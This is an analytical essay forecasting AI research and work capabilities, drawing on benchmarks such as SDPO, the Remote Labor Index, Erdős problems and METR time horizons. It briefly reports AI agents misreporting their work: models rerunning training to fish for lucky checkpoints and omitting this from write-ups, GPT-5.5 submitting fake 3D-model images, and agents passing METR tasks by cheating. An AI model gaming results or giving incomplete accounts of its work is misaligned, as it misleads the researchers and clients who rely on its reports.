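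On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure was only 15% when compared at similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. A researcher would have to check everything such an agent reported, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

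Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents a broader task. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web, where the human answers had not yet appeared. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

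The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the human authors took. But they tested their ideas on small, artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

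The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The bigger weakness is that there were only two papers. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 49% chance of failing twice in a row, so the result rules out a reliable AI researcher but not an occasionally successful one.

AI has done better when the goal is to apply or tune known methods. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded request. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not mention it in the 81-page document it published about the models. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model faster. Some agents were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but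 none found a fundamentally new method.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can do paid work to a client's satisfaction. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

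The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in October 2025. Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Doubters are therefore still right that agents fail at most freelance projects, but the claim that agents fail at nearly all of them held for about a year.

Some of the gain came from the way people ran the models. In July, a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, while the other models had $50. The gain is just as real for an actual client, but these differences make it harder to tell how much the models themselves had improved.

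### Open problems, questions and theories

OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of related results from about 4,000 attempted problems, a rate of about 9%. This is only a rough success rate, because a family may not correspond to one problem, about half of the results were unverified at release, and OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the 4,000. Someone who predicted that the model would fail on a randomly chosen problem would still have been right about nine times in ten.

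GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 selected Erdős problems, a rate of 3%. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%, so the two rates do not clearly conflict. The problem lists and spending limits also differed.

Success rates are harder to find for posing good questions or building theories. Litt thought in September that AI was still arguably weaker than people at both. The mathematics of 2026 gives this view some support. Bloom, writing in Alon and colleagues, noted that the unit distance disproof contained no powerful new geometric tools of the kind a proof would probably have needed. However, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its work with Claude, according to The Decoder. But deciding what experiment to run next is much easier than finding a question that occupies a field for decades.

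There is no agreed test of whether an AI can pose good research questions. Specialists could rank questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, but their first impressions might be wrong. Counting how many researchers later worked on each question would be better evidence, but it would take years.

### Gowers's argument about hints

In May 2026, in the same collection of remarks, Timothy Gowers proposed a more precise limit, based on the shortest sequence of hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. The hints can be written in bits, using an imaginary book that gives the most commonly useful hints the shortest codes. An expert without a *k*-bit hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers proposed scoring a proof's difficulty as roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint.

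For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This could take only one bit in the book, but Gowers thought it should count for more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. If an expert had given it a 5% chance, the hint would supply log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits. Further hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid and to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers thought the whole sequence was fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the related Erdős distinct distances problem would have needed a much longer sequence because it relied on several surprising ideas.

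AI might be good at proofs that need only short hints and poor at those that need longer ones. Its wide knowledge and persistence help when the hints are short, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible hints. A system that makes 1,000 times as many attempts as a person can therefore find hints only about ten bits longer. Blind search for a 40-bit hint would take up to about 10¹² attempts, so AI would have to recognise promising ideas, as mathematicians do.

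Gowers doubted that this limit would last even two years. He wrote that it would last only if AI searched through possible hints much less efficiently than people, and he saw no obvious sign of that in the model's reasoning. He also pointed out that proofs needing long hints are very difficult for people too.

Later results have weakened the case for such a limit. Binder's count showed that AI can do more than find counterexamples. It is less clear whether it can find proofs that need long hints. Two of the October solutions that impressed Sauer used a trick he already knew, and a reference to the right papers would be a short hint. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge's choice of setting was a hint. The proof's length of 250,000 pages doesn't settle the question, because a long calculation may need no hints.

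To test Gowers's limit directly, mathematicians with unpublished proofs could write a sequence of hints for each proof in advance, then reveal them one at a time to AI systems and to specialists. If AI needed many more hints than the specialists did, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the proofs, the limit would be real.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses a simpler measure of difficulty, the time a task takes a person. Its current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) reports that 31 of them take eight hours or longer. METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon in four steps:

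1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure.
2. The agent attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating and correct their scores.
4. METR fits a curve, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is ½, or 2^(α/β).

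If an agent has a 12-hour horizon and β is 0.6, it has about a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the human times to those of a new employee or contractor, because somebody who already knew the project would be faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

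The time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete as measured by how long those tasks take people, doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161). In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

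Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

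*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to a working week, month and year, and describes the resulting dates as extrapolations, not forecasts that AI will replace products. The table shows a simpler version of this calculation, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Task length | Date if the horizon doubles every 131 days | Date if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
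| 40 hours (a week) | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | September 2028 | January 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its published series stops in May 2026. When it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain attempts (METR, 2026). Nobody can therefore check whether AI reached the 40-hour mark in September, and resolving a forecast about the 167-hour mark would require a new set of tasks.

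### Whether progress spreads beyond checkable tasks

The fast progress described so far was largely on tasks that a program can check. Mathematics and coding are poor guides to other work if progress stays limited to such tasks, but if it spreads, doubts about less checkable tasks may soon prove wrong too.

Several results suggest that AI progress spreads from one kind of task to another. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. Epoch AI reports that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Because a program can easily tell who has won a game, these results mainly show progress spreading from some checkable tasks to others.

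The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because its projects are hard to check. Its organisers tried AI graders, which rated GPT-5.5's work nearly three times too highly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model. Developers could not easily have trained agents on such unreliable grades, yet human graders' scores rose sixteenfold in about a year.

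Evidence from office work points the other way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic tests.

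Some failures come from the test set-up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the test software kept the model's private reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. The official software had discarded the reasoning after every move. A low score on a new kind of task may therefore partly reflect the testers' inexperience with running it.

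METR's work on other subjects could reconcile the two sides. It found similar exponential growth in several domains, but from very different starting points. If AI's time horizon in one domain is 100 times shorter than in software, and both double every 131 days, that domain is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings behind, or about 2.4 years. The gap would become a lasting limit only if growth in that domain stopped or was much slower than in software.

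Outside software, the time a task takes people may not be the right measure of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI, so applying METR's trend directly to freelance work would not reliably predict when AI will be able to do it.

### Barriers, base rates and trends

An expert who judges barriers asks why AI fails and what would have to change. Kirgis and colleagues' account of poor judgement and wasted budgets is useful for this because developers can work on each fault and later tests can check for it. But it is a mistake to assume, as many earlier doubters did, that such faults will last.

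When Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

A base rate comes from counting how often similar doubts have failed. The earlier table of ten doubts can't supply one, because it leaves out the doubts that held up. Fixed lists of problems are better, but their solve rates vary widely: about 9% for OpenAI's 4,000 problems, 20% for Epoch AI's 49 open problems if solutions with human help count, and nearly a third for Binder's top 300. A forecaster has to decide which list most resembles the task in question, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the calculation does.

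Trend extrapolation at least produces a number that later results can test. Suppose that in July 2026 a forecaster had only the first and latest scores on the Remote Labor Index, 2.5% and 16.1%, eight months apart. A straight line would have predicted about 23% for November. Assuming that the odds of success kept growing by the same factor each month would have given about 34%. The reported score was 41.3%, so the second forecast was closer but still too low. One success is weak evidence for a method, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario shows that forecasts built on rapid growth can also predict progress sooner than it happens.

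Trends can also change speed. In April 2026 Denain and Barry, writing for Epoch AI, found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster who had extended the older trend would have underestimated progress. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow, continue or speed up dramatically.

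It makes sense to use trends to estimate when AI will be able to do a task, knowledge of barriers to judge whether a trend applies to that task, and base rates to check that the final probability isn't too extreme.

### A testable forecast about original research

The claim that "AI cannot do original research" is false if it means that AI has never done any, because the unit distance proof was original. It may still be true if it means that AI cannot do original research in particular fields, or cannot do it reliably. The version of the claim below concerns machine learning and adapts the method of Kirgis and colleagues.

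| Part of the forecast | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer the central questions of ten unpublished machine-learning papers |
| Choice of papers | An independent group chooses them before the test |
| System | One publicly available AI agent, with no human help once it has the question |
| Limits | Six days, $10,000 and one submission per question |
| Grading | Three specialists grade the AI and human papers without knowing which is which |
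| Pass mark | At least three AI papers get a median grade of 5 or 6 out of 6, and their results hold up when someone reruns the code |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability of a pass | 45% |
| If nobody runs the test | The forecast is void |

The pass mark is only three papers in ten because conference reviewing is erratic. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A weak agent would still be unlikely to pass by luck. An agent with a 10% chance of acceptance on each paper would pass the test only 7% of the time, compared with 62% for an agent with a 30% chance and 95% for one with a 50% chance.

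The 45% combines three rough estimates. One extrapolates the trend and assumes that a paper represents 500 hours of one person's work. On the curve with β = 0.6, an agent with a 30% chance of completing such a task has a horizon of about 190 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 190 hours in July 2027 at the faster growth rate and in March 2028 at the slower one. The deadline falls between those dates, which suggests a probability of about 50%.

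Three tests on which AI first scored below 10% provide a base rate. Scores on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index passed 30% within 13 months, about the time left before the deadline, but scores on MATH took 16 months. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, puts the base rate at (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. That is probably too high, because people write more about tests whose scores rise quickly.

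The barriers suggest a lower figure, perhaps 30%. Agents failed both earlier research tests, their mistakes were mainly errors of judgement, and newer models struggled with SDPO even when they knew the idea. The three estimates average 47%, but METR's tasks are tidier than research, so 45% is reasonable. Someone who trusted one method much more than the others could defend anything from 30% to 60%.

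The forecaster should also decide in advance what would change the estimate. Suppose somebody tries five new questions in June 2027 under the same rules. The probability might rise to 70% if at least one AI paper reaches the required grade, and fall to 30% if none does. The average of these two revised forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the present forecast of 45%. If *x* is the chance of at least one success in June, then 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.45, so *x* = 0.375. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a success in June is higher than 37.5% should raise the 45% now.

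The probability should also fall if companies stop releasing their best agents, because the terms require a publicly available agent. That drop would not be evidence that AI had become worse at research.

Even someone who expects most doubts about AI to prove wrong should not expect all of them to. Five claimed limits, for example, are inventing training methods, open-ended research, freelance projects, proofs that need long hints, and building theories. If AI has a 70% chance of overcoming each one by the end of 2028 and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it overcomes all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. One better general model could overcome several at once, which would raise that chance, but it can't exceed 70%.
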